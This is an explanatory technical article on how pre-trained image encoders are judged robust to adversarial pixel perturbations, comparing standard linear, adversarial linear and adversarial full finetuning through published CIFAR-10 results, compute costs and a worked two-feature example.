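# Judging robust representations by standard linear, adversarial linear and adversarial full finetuning

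## What does it mean to call a pre-trained encoder robust?

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a feature vector, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that summarises what the image shows. In pre-training, engineers train the encoder once on a large collection of images, often without labels, and then reuse it for many tasks. To classify images, they add a linear head, a single layer that multiplies the feature vector by a weight matrix and outputs one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

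A change to the pixels that is too small for a person to notice can change the class that a classifier of this kind predicts. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to pre-train encoders to resist such changes, so that anyone who reuses the encoder gets the protection too.

An encoder doesn't predict classes on its own, so testing its robustness requires building a classifier on top of it. The usual options are training a linear head on clean images (standard linear finetuning, SLF), training a linear head on attacked images (adversarial linear finetuning, ALF), or training the encoder and head together on attacked images (adversarial full finetuning, AFF). The same encoder can score very differently under these three methods.

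### Attacks, and training against them

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. If a classifier correctly puts an image *x* in class *c*, an adversarial example is another valid image, within distance ε of *x*, for which the classifier gives some other class the highest score. The distance ε is called the perturbation budget. Most of the experiments on robust encoders measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel value and set ε to 8/255, which lets the attacker shift each value by at most eight steps on the 0 to 255 scale. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under attack. True robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy, because an attacker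 can always leave an image unchanged.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to test networks and to train them. The attacker computes how the classifier's loss *L* (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) responds to each pixel, moves every pixel a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the budget, and repeats:

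$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *y* for the correct label and Π for the projection back into the budget. Tests commonly use 20 attack steps.

PGD can miss adversarial examples, so a PGD score is only an upper bound on robustness. AutoAttack, introduced by Croce and Hein, is a stronger test. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, the gradient-based attack FAB, and Square Attack, which uses the classifier's outputs but not its gradients. It needs no tuning for each defence. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models, and nearly all had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. By 2022 the RobustBench leaderboard was using it to score more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically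 Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

The main defence is adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the change δ within the budget that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, PGD runs before each weight update, and ten attack steps make training take roughly ten times as much compute. In 2017 this method gave 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes that most later work on robust encoders also uses.

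TRADES is a variant that makes the balance between clean and robust accuracy explicit. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) start by splitting robust error into natural error (mistakes on clean images) and boundary error (images that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary). Their toy example shows that lowering one can greatly raise the other. Points lie on a line, and the correct label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that gets every point right has zero natural error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can push any point into the neighbouring stripe. A classifier that labels every point positive is wrong half the time, but its robust error is only 50% because no attack changes its answer.

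The TRADES loss has one term for each part. In the notation of *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of 40 pre-trained encoders, it is

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = L_{\text{CE}}(f(x), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\right)$$

where *f* is the whole classifier and *x'* the attacked image. The cross-entropy term *L*<sub>CE</sub> is the usual classification loss on the clean image. The KL term measures how much the predicted probabilities change under attack, and the weight β sets how much that change counts.

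### Why an encoder has no robust accuracy of its own

Everything above requires classes, because an adversarial example is one that changes the predicted class, and an encoder doesn't predict one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* to justify using labels to test a label-free method. They argue that nobody can evaluate the representation without a classifier trained on labels.

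Skipping the classifier and measuring how far the features move under attack doesn't work very well as an alternative. An encoder that outputs the same vector for every image is perfectly stable, but its features are useless. The distances also depend on the scale of the features. Doubling every feature doubles every distance, yet a classifier with halved weights makes the same decisions as before.

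Even for a useful encoder, the effect of a given movement in the features depends on the head. Suppose the head has weights *w*<sub>c</sub> for the correct class and *w*<sub>k</sub> for a rival, and the correct class leads by a margin *m*. An attack that moves the features by Δ puts the rival ahead when (*w*<sub>k</sub> − *w*<sub>c</sub>)·Δ is greater than *m*. The direction of the movement therefore matters as well as its size, and which directions are dangerous depends on the head's weights. One head may put large weights on features that an attacker can easily shift, while another on the same encoder puts them on steadier features. Training on clean images does not steer the head towards the steadier ones.

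In *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) froze one encoder and trained two linear heads on it using CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy under PGD was 40.27% with the head trained on clean images and 47.69% with the head trained on attacked images, even though the encoder's weights were the same.

The spread is much wider when finetuning can also change the encoder. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially pre-trained a network and then finetuned it for CIFAR-10 in four ways. With the pre-trained part frozen, robust accuracy was 6.30% after finetuning on clean images and 37.65% after finetuning on adversarial ones. When they retrained the whole network, it was 0% and 51.05% respectively. The pre-trained part was only the first three blocks of the network, so even the frozen versions trained much more than a linear head. It is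 hard to say which of the four numbers measures the robustness of the pre-trained weights.

Calling an encoder "robust" is therefore shorthand for saying that a stated procedure produces a classifier from it with high robust accuracy under a stated attack and budget. The claim has no definite meaning unless the procedure is specified.

### Contrastive pre-training, with and without an attacker

Most of the encoders in this literature come from contrastive learning, usually a method called SimCLR. *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. SimCLR makes two altered copies, or views, of an unlabelled image by random cropping and colour distortion. Each view passes through the encoder and then a small extra network, the projector, which outputs a vector. Training makes the two vectors agree with each other and disagree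 with the vectors of other images. The projector is discarded after training, leaving the encoder.

For a view with vector *z*, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^{+})/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^{+})/\tau) + \sum_{z^{-}}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^{-})/\tau)}$$

Here *z*<sup>+</sup>, called the positive, is the vector of the other view of the same image, and each *z*<sup>−</sup> is the vector of a different image. The function sim is cosine similarity, and the temperature τ controls how sharply the loss separates near matches from distant ones. The loss amounts to a classification problem in which every image is its own class.

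Ordinary SimCLR training produces good features but almost no robustness. Kim and colleagues put a linear head on an encoder trained this way and measured 91.25% clean accuracy and 0.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The training is meant to make features ignore changes to the image, but it uses random crops and colour shifts, while an attacker looks for the worst change available.

The natural fix is to put an attacker into the pre-training. PGD normally raises the classification loss, which needs a label. Kim and colleagues, and independently Jiang and colleagues, replaced it with the contrastive loss. The attacker now changes the pixels of a view so that its vector drifts away from the other view of the same image and towards other images, and no step of this needs a label. The encoder then trains to undo the damage:

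$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell_{\text{con}}\left(t(x)+\delta,\; t'(x)\right)\right]$$

where *t* and *t'* are the two random alterations. It is the same min-max problem as before with a different loss inside.

Several pre-training methods recur in comparisons of the three protocols:

- AP-DPE (2020), from Chen and colleagues, predates the contrastive methods and trains under attack on three label-free puzzles at once: filling in a masked patch, naming the angle of a rotated image, and reassembling shuffled tiles.
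- RoCL (2020) is the method of Kim and colleagues, who add the attacked copy of an image as an extra positive.
- ACL (2020), from Jiang and colleagues, adds a contrastive loss on two clean views to one on two attacked views, and keeps separate normalisation settings for clean and attacked images because their feature statistics differ.
- AdvCL (2021) comes from Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*; it attacks the original image instead of a cropped view, adds a view with only the fine detail, and trains on pseudo-labels that come from clustering the images.
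- DeACL (2022) splits the job in two: ordinary contrastive learning produces a teacher encoder, and adversarial training then teaches a student encoder to match the teacher's features.
- DynACL (2023), which Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, built on ACL, starts with strong crops and colour shifts and gradually weakens them; DynACL++ adds a short round of adversarial training on cluster pseudo-labels.
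- ProFeAT (2024), from Addepalli, Dey and Babu (2024), in *ProFeAT*, keeps DeACL's teacher and student but puts a projector on the student, so that the student's own features need not copy the teacher's.

The usual comparison is supervised adversarial training, the plain min-max recipe with real labels from start to finish.

### Robustness that does not carry over

The label-free methods make the encoder robust at one task (telling images apart or solving puzzles), but researchers then test it at another (telling classes apart). Supervised adversarial training avoids this problem, which Fan and colleagues called cross-task robustness transferability. They claimed that robustness can fail to carry over even when the images in both stages come from the same distribution.

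Their CIFAR-10 results show how large the loss can be. With a linear head trained on clean images, the AP-DPE encoder reached 78.30% clean accuracy and the encoder from supervised adversarial training reached 79.77%. Under PGD attack, their accuracy was 18.22% and 44.40%. Both encoders were adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 images and had nearly equal clean accuracy, so neither familiarity with the dataset nor the general quality of the features can explain the difference.

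Contrastive pre-training without labels may leave an encoder well defended in directions that don't matter for the later task and poorly defended in some that do. During pre-training, an attack succeeds if it makes one cat look like another cat, though this would not harm a classifier that separates cats from dogs. An attack on that classifier has to move a cat across the boundary between the two classes, and pre-training without labels doesn't specify where that boundary is.

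It is less clear how much of the shortfall comes from the change of task, and Fan and colleagues' experiments suggest that the choice of which image to attack matters more. They use pseudo-labels to address the mismatch, since clusters roughly approximate classes, but removing them from AdvCL lowered robust accuracy only from 50.45% to 48.89%. Designs that attacked the cropped and recoloured views, as earlier methods had, reached at most 43.51%, while attacking the original image raised this to 50.19%.

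Luo and colleagues reached a similar view in a different way. They measured the statistical distance between augmented training images and plain test images, which was about six times as large for self-supervised adversarial training as for supervised adversarial training. Some crops were so aggressive that images from different classes became identical patches of black or white. ACL scored 37.62% under AutoAttack with a head trained on clean images. Gradually weakening the augmentations during training raised that to 45.04%. Adding only the pseudo-label stage, which targets the change of task, raised it to 43.24%, and using both gave 46.46%. The pseudo-label stage therefore added 5.62 points on its own but only 1.42 when combined with the weakened augmentations.

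This weakens the "same distribution" part of the original claim. Both stages use the same dataset, but an encoder pre-trained mostly on distorted crops has not really been trained on the kind of images used in the test.

Still, the change of task probably lowers accuracy somewhat. Addepalli and colleagues trained student encoders on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, using different teachers. A self-supervised teacher with 70.85% clean accuracy produced a student with 24.63% robust accuracy. A teacher trained on the class labels with TRADES had only 59.88% clean accuracy, but its student reached 27.17% robust accuracy. The TRADES teacher was itself robust, which may also explain the difference. But the pattern was the same in training without attacks. A self-supervised teacher at 70.85% produced a student with 64.90% accuracy, while a supervised teacher deliberately undertrained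 to 69.96% produced one with 71.73%.

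## How is each of the three protocols carried out?

SLF, ALF and AFF all start from the same pre-trained encoder and end with a complete classifier. They differ in which weights they train and whether they train on clean or adversarial images.

### The three objectives

Let *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) be the feature vector that an encoder with weights θ computes for an image *x*, and let *w* be the weight matrix of the linear head, so that *w f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) is the list of class scores. Pre-training supplies one particular set of encoder weights, θ<sub>0</sub>. With *L* as the cross-entropy loss, the protocols solve these problems:

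$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{SLF:}\quad & \min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L\left(w f_{\theta_0}(x),\, y\right)\right]\\
\text{ALF:}\quad & \min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\left(w f_{\theta_0}(x+\delta),\, y\right)\right]\\
\text{AFF:}\quad & \min_{w,\,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\left(w f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\, y\right)\right]
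\end{aligned}
$$

The symbols under each "min" are the weights that training changes.

| Protocol | Trained weights | Training images | Use of the pre-trained weights θ<sub>0</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLF | head *w* | clean | fixed throughout |
| ALF | head *w* | attacked | fixed throughout |
| AFF | head *w* and encoder θ | attacked | starting point only |

The AFF formula doesn't contain the pre-trained weights θ<sub>0</sub>. They affect the result only because training starts from them and stops after a limited number of steps.

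The test is the same in all three cases. The attacker gets the finished classifier, head and encoder together, and searches for a change within the budget that makes it wrong:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_k \left(w f_{\theta}(x_i+\delta)\right)_k = y_i\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the prediction is correct, so an image counts as correct only if no allowed change δ makes the prediction wrong. To run PGD, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss from the class scores back through the head and every layer of the encoder to the pixels. The attacker does the same for SLF, since "standard" in its name describes only the training images. SLF's robust accuracy is therefore measured by attacking a head that was trained without attacks.

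### One training step of each

An SLF step begins with a batch of clean images. The frozen encoder turns each into a feature vector, the head turns that into scores, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities *p*<sub>k</sub>. The gradient of the loss for the weights of class *k* is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \left(p_k - \mathbf{1}[y=k]\right) f_{\theta_0}(x)$$

The update moves the correct class's weights towards the image's feature vector. It moves every other class's weights away from that vector, in proportion to the probability the head wrongly assigned to that class. The calculation stops at the head. This is ordinary logistic regression on a fixed set of vectors, which can be computed once and stored if training skips random crops and flips.

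Each ALF training step first builds the attack with PGD, which starts each image at a random point inside the budget and usually takes ten steps, each requiring a forward and backward pass through the encoder. Kim and colleagues used a step size of 0.007, or about 1.8/255, so ten steps are just enough to move a pixel from one edge of an 8/255 budget to the other. The head then gets the same update as in SLF, with *f*(*x*+δ) in place of *f*(*x*). These vectors can't be stored for later updates because the attack depends on the head, which changes with each update.

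AFF builds its attack the same way but updates the encoder as well as the head, so the encoder is different for the next batch. Most papers use the TRADES loss instead of plain cross-entropy on attacked images. With TRADES, the network processes a clean and an attacked copy of each image, and the attack is designed to increase the difference between the two predictions, so building it doesn't require a label.

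Jiang and colleagues, whose AFF recipe later papers copied, set the TRADES weight β to 6 and initialized the new head to zero. With a zero head, every class gets the same probability for every image. The gradient that reaches the encoder is multiplied by the head's weights *w*, so it is also zero. The first step therefore changes only the head, and the encoder starts to change at the second step.

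### The usual recipe

Fan and colleagues gave one schedule for all three protocols. Training runs for 25 epochs (full passes over the training images) with a learning rate of 0.1, which sets the size of each weight update. They cut the rate to a tenth at epoch 15 and again at epoch 20. ALF and AFF train on 10-step PGD attacks at 8/255, and AFF uses the TRADES loss. Other papers use the same objectives with different settings:

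| Source | Protocol | Epochs | First learning rate | Epochs of tenfold cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | AFF | 100 | 0.1 | 30, 50 |
| Kim and colleagues | SLF | 150 | 0.1 | 30, 50, 100 |
| Kim and colleagues | ALF | 150 | 0.02 | 30, 50, 100 |
| Jiang and colleagues | AFF | 25 | 0.1 | 15, 20 |
| Fan and colleagues | SLF, ALF, AFF | 25 | 0.1 | 15, 20 |
| Luo and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | SLF, ALF | 25 | 0.01 | 10, 20 |
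| Luo and colleagues | AFF | 25 | 0.1 | 15, 20 |

Robust accuracy goes up and down during training, so a recipe also needs a rule for which version of the classifier to score. Chen and colleagues picked the version with the best clean accuracy, while Jiang and colleagues picked the one with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. Fan and colleagues reported the best model for every method and setting, and Luo and colleagues reported the last one.

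For encoders from the ACL family, whoever runs the protocol must also choose between the normalisation settings for clean images and those for attacked images. Jiang and colleagues normally use the set for attacked images. When they trained an ALF head on an encoder with that set, robust accuracy was 44.22%, compared with 0.28% with the set for clean images, although all the other encoder weights were the same. A paper that reports an ACL score without naming the set therefore omits essential information.

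### Why the training loss can only fall from SLF to ALF to AFF

The three protocols nest inside one another. ALF searches over all linear heads on the frozen encoder, and the SLF head is one of them. AFF searches over all heads and all encoder weights, so it could return the ALF solution by leaving the encoder alone. Write *R*(*w*, θ) for the average adversarial loss on the training images, the quantity that ALF and AFF minimise, and *w*<sub>S</sub> for the head that SLF finds. Then

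$$R(w_S,\theta_0)\;\ge\;\min_{w} R(w,\theta_0)\;\ge\;\min_{w,\,\theta} R(w,\theta)$$

The argument assumes the same adversarial loss throughout and perfect optimisation. The second assumption is fairly realistic when only the head is trained. For any fixed image, cross-entropy is convex in *w*, and the maximum of convex functions is convex, so the exact ALF problem has no bad local minima. In practice, though, PGD may miss the worst change to the image. AFF may also have bad local minima, because its loss is not convex in the encoder's weights. The first assumption does not hold in the usual recipe, which uses the TRADES loss for AFF and plain cross-entropy for ALF.

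Even where the inequality holds, it applies to loss on the training images, whereas the protocols report accuracy on test images. An encoder with millions of free weights can fit the particular attacks used in training without becoming more robust on new images. Jiang and colleagues saw this when they finetuned an ACL encoder for longer and delayed the learning-rate cut. Robust accuracy started to fall before the cut and ended 1.0 point lower. AFF can also overwrite good features that can't be relearned from a small finetuning dataset.

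*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (Zhao and Bagchi, 2025) includes clear cases where the order of ALF and AFF reverses between datasets. Zhao and Bagchi took a Swin transformer, a large image encoder built from attention layers, that had been adversarially pretrained on ImageNet (over a million labelled photographs), and finetuned it on five smaller datasets. On CIFAR-10, AFF reached 60.08% robust accuracy and ALF only 35.19%. On Stanford Dogs (dog breeds), ALF reached 34.15% and AFF 24.48%, and ALF's clean accuracy was also higher, at 88.02% against 65.28%. ALF also led on Caltech256, by about three points.

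Stanford Dogs takes its photographs from ImageNet, so the frozen encoder had probably already learned most of what the task needs, and full finetuning was more likely to hurt than help. This makes the dataset a rather favourable test for ALF. The Caltech256 result is less open to this objection, but the margin is much smaller.

AFF can also score below ALF because of poor training. Kim and colleagues reported 47.69% for RoCL with an adversarially trained head but only 40.77% after adversarial training of the whole network. Fan and colleagues later got 51.35% from RoCL with AFF, so the low figure probably reflects the finetuning recipe more than the encoder. When AFF scores lower, it's worth checking the recipe before drawing conclusions about the pre-training.

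### Where the protocols and their names came from

AFF is the oldest of the three adversarial options in this literature. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika adversarially finetuned networks pre-trained with labels in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), which Kim and colleagues cite as a forerunner. In March 2020, Chen and colleagues applied the idea to pre-training without labels. They tried four kinds of finetuning, and AFF is the one that retrained the whole network on attacked images.

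In their two options with a frozen pre-trained part, they also trained the network's later layers from random weights, so these options are not quite SLF and ALF. The extra trained layers can correct weaknesses in the frozen features that a linear head could not.

Kim and colleagues introduced ALF itself later in 2020, calling it robust linear evaluation. Training a linear head on a frozen encoder was already the normal way to judge label-free pre-training, and Kim and colleagues first evaluated RoCL that way. They argued that a proper test of robustness to a specific type of attack should also train the head on that attack. They also noted that ALF is useful in practice because it turns a pre-trained encoder into a robust classifier without retraining the encoder. Their main results table includes results for a clean head, an adversarial head and full adversarial finetuning, but only RoCL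 has results for all three.

Jiang and colleagues independently arrived at the same procedure in the same year. They started from the linear separability test in the original SimCLR work, which measures how well a flat boundary in feature space can divide the classes. They trained the linear classifier on attacked images instead and called its robust accuracy the "adversarial linear separability" of the features. This was a side experiment, and their main comparisons used AFF because they wanted to know whether pre-training gives adversarial training a better start.

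Fan and colleagues introduced the names SLF, ALF and AFF in 2021. They argued that pre-training is appealing because finetuning afterwards takes little computation, and that AFF makes the advantage of robust pre-training less significant because it updates every weight. They therefore set out to build an encoder that stays robust under SLF. They report SLF and AFF results in their main tables, and ALF results only in a smaller comparison on CIFAR-10.

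The argument is strong for someone who wants to reuse one encoder for many tasks with little compute, but weaker for someone who wants the most robust classifier possible and has the compute for adversarial training anyway. Neither group has a reason to ignore the other's protocol when comparing encoders. In 2023, Luo and colleagues reported results under all three protocols for seven pre-training methods.

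### The fourth combination

The encoder can be frozen or trained, and the images can be clean or adversarial, which makes four combinations. The three protocols omit standard full finetuning, which trains the whole model on clean images and is by far the most common way to finetune image encoders in general. Fan and colleagues said they left it out because a model cannot preserve its robustness through it, and they cited Chen and colleagues for this claim.

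In Chen and colleagues' experiments, full finetuning on clean images always gave 0% robust accuracy and more than 93% clean accuracy. This held for all three label-free puzzles, with or without attacks in pre-training, and for models with no pre-training. Because every encoder ended up with zero robust accuracy, this protocol can't be used to distinguish robust encoders from fragile ones.

This happens because the clean loss doesn't reward the encoder for staying robust, and fragile pixel patterns often help to tell classes apart on clean images. Training can therefore make the encoder rely on those patterns again, and it did. For one of the puzzles, clean accuracy was 78.93% with the pre-trained blocks frozen and 94.69% with everything trainable. SLF uses the same loss on the same images but can't damage the encoder in this way, because it keeps the encoder's weights fixed.

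"Not possible" may be slightly too strong, though. Chen and colleagues trained for around 90 epochs from a learning rate of 0.1, which can change the encoder a lot, and a short finetuning run with tiny updates might leave some robustness intact. Zhao and Bagchi mention early transfer-learning work that kept some robustness without using attacks in finetuning, but it took deliberate steps to do so. If robustness did survive a short run, the score would depend mainly on how gently the researcher finetuned, which is a poor basis for comparing encoders.

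### What each protocol costs

Fan and colleagues measured 5.58 seconds per epoch for SLF and 136.08 seconds for AFF, about 24 times as long. Over 25 epochs, SLF takes a little over two minutes and AFF takes 57. Both are short compared with pre-training, which took about 105 hours for AdvCL in their timings, so the developer of a new method has little reason to skip AFF to save time. The difference matters more to people who adapt a finished encoder to dozens of tasks or work with larger networks.

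These two figures don't reveal whether the expense comes from the attacks or from training the encoder, since AFF adds both. Zhao and Bagchi separated the two by timing their Swin transformer for 40 epochs on Caltech256, using 7-step PGD on one Nvidia A100 processor:

| | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder, linear head | 0.71 hours (SLF) | 11.98 hours (ALF) |
| Everything trained | 2.26 hours | 13.50 hours (AFF) |

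Linear finetuning took almost 17 times as long with attacks as without them. Freezing the encoder saved about one and a half hours in both cases, which was more than two thirds of the total on clean images but only 11% on attacked images. On these figures, ALF hardly deserves the reputation as a lightweight protocol that it has for training so few weights.

The pattern follows from a rough count of the computation, measured in forward passes through the encoder. Sending a gradient back from the class scores to the pixels takes about as much computation as one forward pass, and computing the gradients for the encoder's weights takes about as much again. SLF needs only the forward pass, since its gradient stops at the head. A full update of the encoder needs all three units. An attack step needs two, even when the encoder is frozen, because the attacker still needs the gradient at the pixels,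 which has to pass back through the encoder.

With *K* attack steps, the work per image is therefore about

$$\text{SLF: } 1 \qquad \text{ALF: } 2K+1 \qquad \text{AFF: } 2K+3$$

For *K* = 7, this gives 15 units for ALF and 17 for AFF, a saving of 12%, close to the measured 11%. At the usual ten steps, the saving shrinks to 9%. The count also roughly fits Fan and colleagues' older figures. TRADES trains on a clean and an attacked copy of each image, which brings AFF to about 26 units at ten steps, and they measured 24. By the same count, ALF would have taken nearly two minutes per epoch on their hardware.

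Shortening the attack reduces the compute ALF needs. Zhao and Bagchi replaced PGD with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step. A network trained from scratch with FGSM often learns to resist the one-step attack and then suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to PGD, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. When they started from a robust encoder, they saw no such collapse at 8/255. With a linear head, training stayed stable even at 32/255, while full finetuning began to fail at 12/255. They suspect that having few trainable weights prevents the collapse, because the features can't change to suit the weak attack.

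On Caltech256, the one-step version cut the time for ALF from about 12 hours to 2.3, while robust accuracy under PGD fell only from 53.43% to 52.21%. Accuracy fell more on CIFAR-10, from 35.19% to 32.46%. With a single attack step, freezing the encoder also becomes worthwhile again, taking about 40% less time than full finetuning. All the encoders tested were pre-trained with supervised adversarial training on ImageNet, so a less robust encoder from contrastive pre-training might not allow the same shortcut.

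## What do the two frozen-encoder protocols reveal about an encoder?

SLF and ALF don't change the encoder, so an attacker with a given budget can produce the same set of feature vectors, *S*(*x*), from an image *x* under both. This set depends on the encoder and the budget but not on the head. A linear head divides the feature space into one region per class, with flat boundaries. It classifies *x* robustly only if all of *S*(*x*) lies in the region of the correct class.

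SLF fits the boundaries to one point from each set, the features of the clean image. Its loss doesn't depend on how far the set extends or in which direction. ALF fits the boundaries to whichever point in each set is currently worst for the head, so it can move a boundary that cuts through a set, though this usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat. But ALF can't shrink the sets. If the set for a photograph of a cat overlaps the set for a photograph of a dog, no head of any kind can classify both robustly, because a head always assigns the same class to the same feature vector.

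### How far the features can move

An attack flips the prediction to a rival class *k* when the feature shift Δ, weighted by the difference between the two classes' head weights, exceeds the clean margin: (*w*<sub>k</sub> − *w*<sub>c</sub>)·Δ > *m*<sub>k</sub>. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, derived a guarantee from this that needs only the length of the shift. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the prediction is safe if every shift within the budget satisfies

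$$\|\Delta\|_2 \le \min_{k\neq c}\frac{m_k}{\|w_c - w_k\|_2}$$

The right-hand side is the distance from the clean features to the nearest boundary. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a long shift doesn't change the prediction if it runs parallel to the boundary.

Nern and colleagues tested the condition on an encoder adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, with an SLF head for CIFAR-10. It held for 13.4% of the test images, and all of those predictions survived the attack. Actual robust accuracy was 42.2%, so the guarantee did not cover roughly two thirds of the robust predictions, because how far features move is much less informative than whether they move towards a boundary.

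### A worked example with two features

In this example with invented numbers, images are either positive or negative, and an encoder has only two features. The steady feature averages +1 for positive images and −1 for negative ones. The fragile feature averages +2 and −2, so it separates the classes better on clean images. Both have independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can shift the steady feature by up to 0.5 and the fragile one by up to 3, both at once.

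A feature can be both useful and fragile. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) includes experiments in which networks trained only on fragile features still did well on ordinary test images.

A head with weights *w* predicts the positive class when its weighted sum of the features is above zero. For a positive image, that sum has mean *w*·μ and standard deviation ‖*w*‖, where μ is the mean feature vector. The accuracy is therefore Φ(*w*·μ/‖*w*‖), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By symmetry, the accuracy is the same for the negative class.

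With enough data, SLF weights the features in proportion to their class averages, which gives the head (1, 2)/√5. The attack moves the average positive image from (1, 2) to (0.5, −1), so the fragile feature now points to the wrong class:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{clean:}\quad & \Phi\left(\tfrac{1\cdot 1 + 2\cdot 2}{\sqrt5}\right) = \Phi(2.24) = 98.7\%\\
\text{robust:}\quad & \Phi\left(\tfrac{1\cdot 0.5 + 2\cdot(-1)}{\sqrt5}\right) = \Phi(-0.67) = 25.1\%
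\end{aligned}
$$

In ALF, any weight on the fragile feature does more harm than good, since the attacker can take away 3 from a feature that contributes only 2. The best head is (1, 0), which uses the steady feature alone:

$$
\text{clean: } \Phi(1) = 84.1\% \qquad \text{robust: } \Phi(0.5) = 69.1\%
$$

ALF gains 44 points of robust accuracy and loses nearly 15 points of clean accuracy. The fragile feature is as fragile as before, but the head no longer uses it and so loses the information it carried about the class.

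AFF can change the feature itself. Suppose it produces an encoder whose fragile feature averages ±1.5 and moves by at most 1. Under attack, the average positive image is then at (0.5, 0.5), and the best head is (1, 1)/√2:

$$
\text{clean: } \Phi\left(\tfrac{1+1.5}{\sqrt2}\right) = \Phi(1.77) = 96.1\% \qquad \text{robust: } \Phi\left(\tfrac{0.5+0.5}{\sqrt2}\right) = \Phi(0.71) = 76.0\%
$$

| Encoder | Head | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
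|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SLF: (1, 2)/√5 | 98.7% | 25.1% |
| Original | ALF: (1, 0) | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| Changed by AFF | (1, 1)/√2 | 96.1% | 76.0% |

The example also shows why the length-based guarantee misses most of the images on which the ALF head is robust. The attacker's full shift has length √(0.5² + 3²) = 3.04, but only the component of length 0.5 affects the head. A guarantee based on the full length would cover about 2% of images, while the head is robust on 69.1%.

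Shrinking the fragile feature's values would not protect an SLF head, because logistic regression could cancel the change with a larger weight, though short training and penalties on large weights limit this in practice. To help SLF, pre-training has to reduce the shift relative to how informative the feature is about the class.

### Evidence from real encoders

Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, tested a close match to this example on real networks. They took networks adversarially trained with labels, froze the encoders, and trained new heads on clean images. Clean accuracy rose, but robust accuracy fell by more. So these encoders still carried useful but fragile information that the original heads had given little weight. An earlier study had found no loss of robustness from the same procedure, but it used only one model.

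When supervised adversarial training is the baseline, SLF replaces the head trained for robustness with one fitted on clean images. The baseline's SLF score is therefore likely to be lower than the original network's robustness.

Kim and colleagues (2020) tested label-free ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 with PGD attacks. Besides the usual attack, which limits the change to each pixel (ℓ∞), they used attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the whole change (ℓ2) or the sum of the absolute pixel changes (ℓ1). Neither the RoCL encoder nor its ALF head was trained on ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks.

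| Encoder and head | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ∞, 16/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, SLF | 91.25% | 0.63% | 0.08% | 2.08% | 25.76% |
| RoCL, SLF | 83.71% | 40.27% | 9.55% | 63.82% | 76.17% |
| RoCL, ALF | 80.43% | 47.69% | 15.53% | 66.19% | 75.05% |

Replacing the SimCLR encoder with RoCL's adds almost 40 points of robust accuracy at 8/255. Switching from SLF to ALF, which changes only how the head is trained, adds 7.42 points and lowers clean accuracy by 3.28 points. A head trained without attacks therefore gets most of RoCL's robustness.

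Kim and colleagues interpreted the ALF head's slightly lower accuracy under ℓ1 attacks as a loss of robustness to attacks that the head had not trained on. The ALF head's lower clean accuracy could also explain the difference, since the ℓ1 attack reduced accuracy from its clean level by 5.38 points with the ALF head, compared with 7.54 points with the SLF head.

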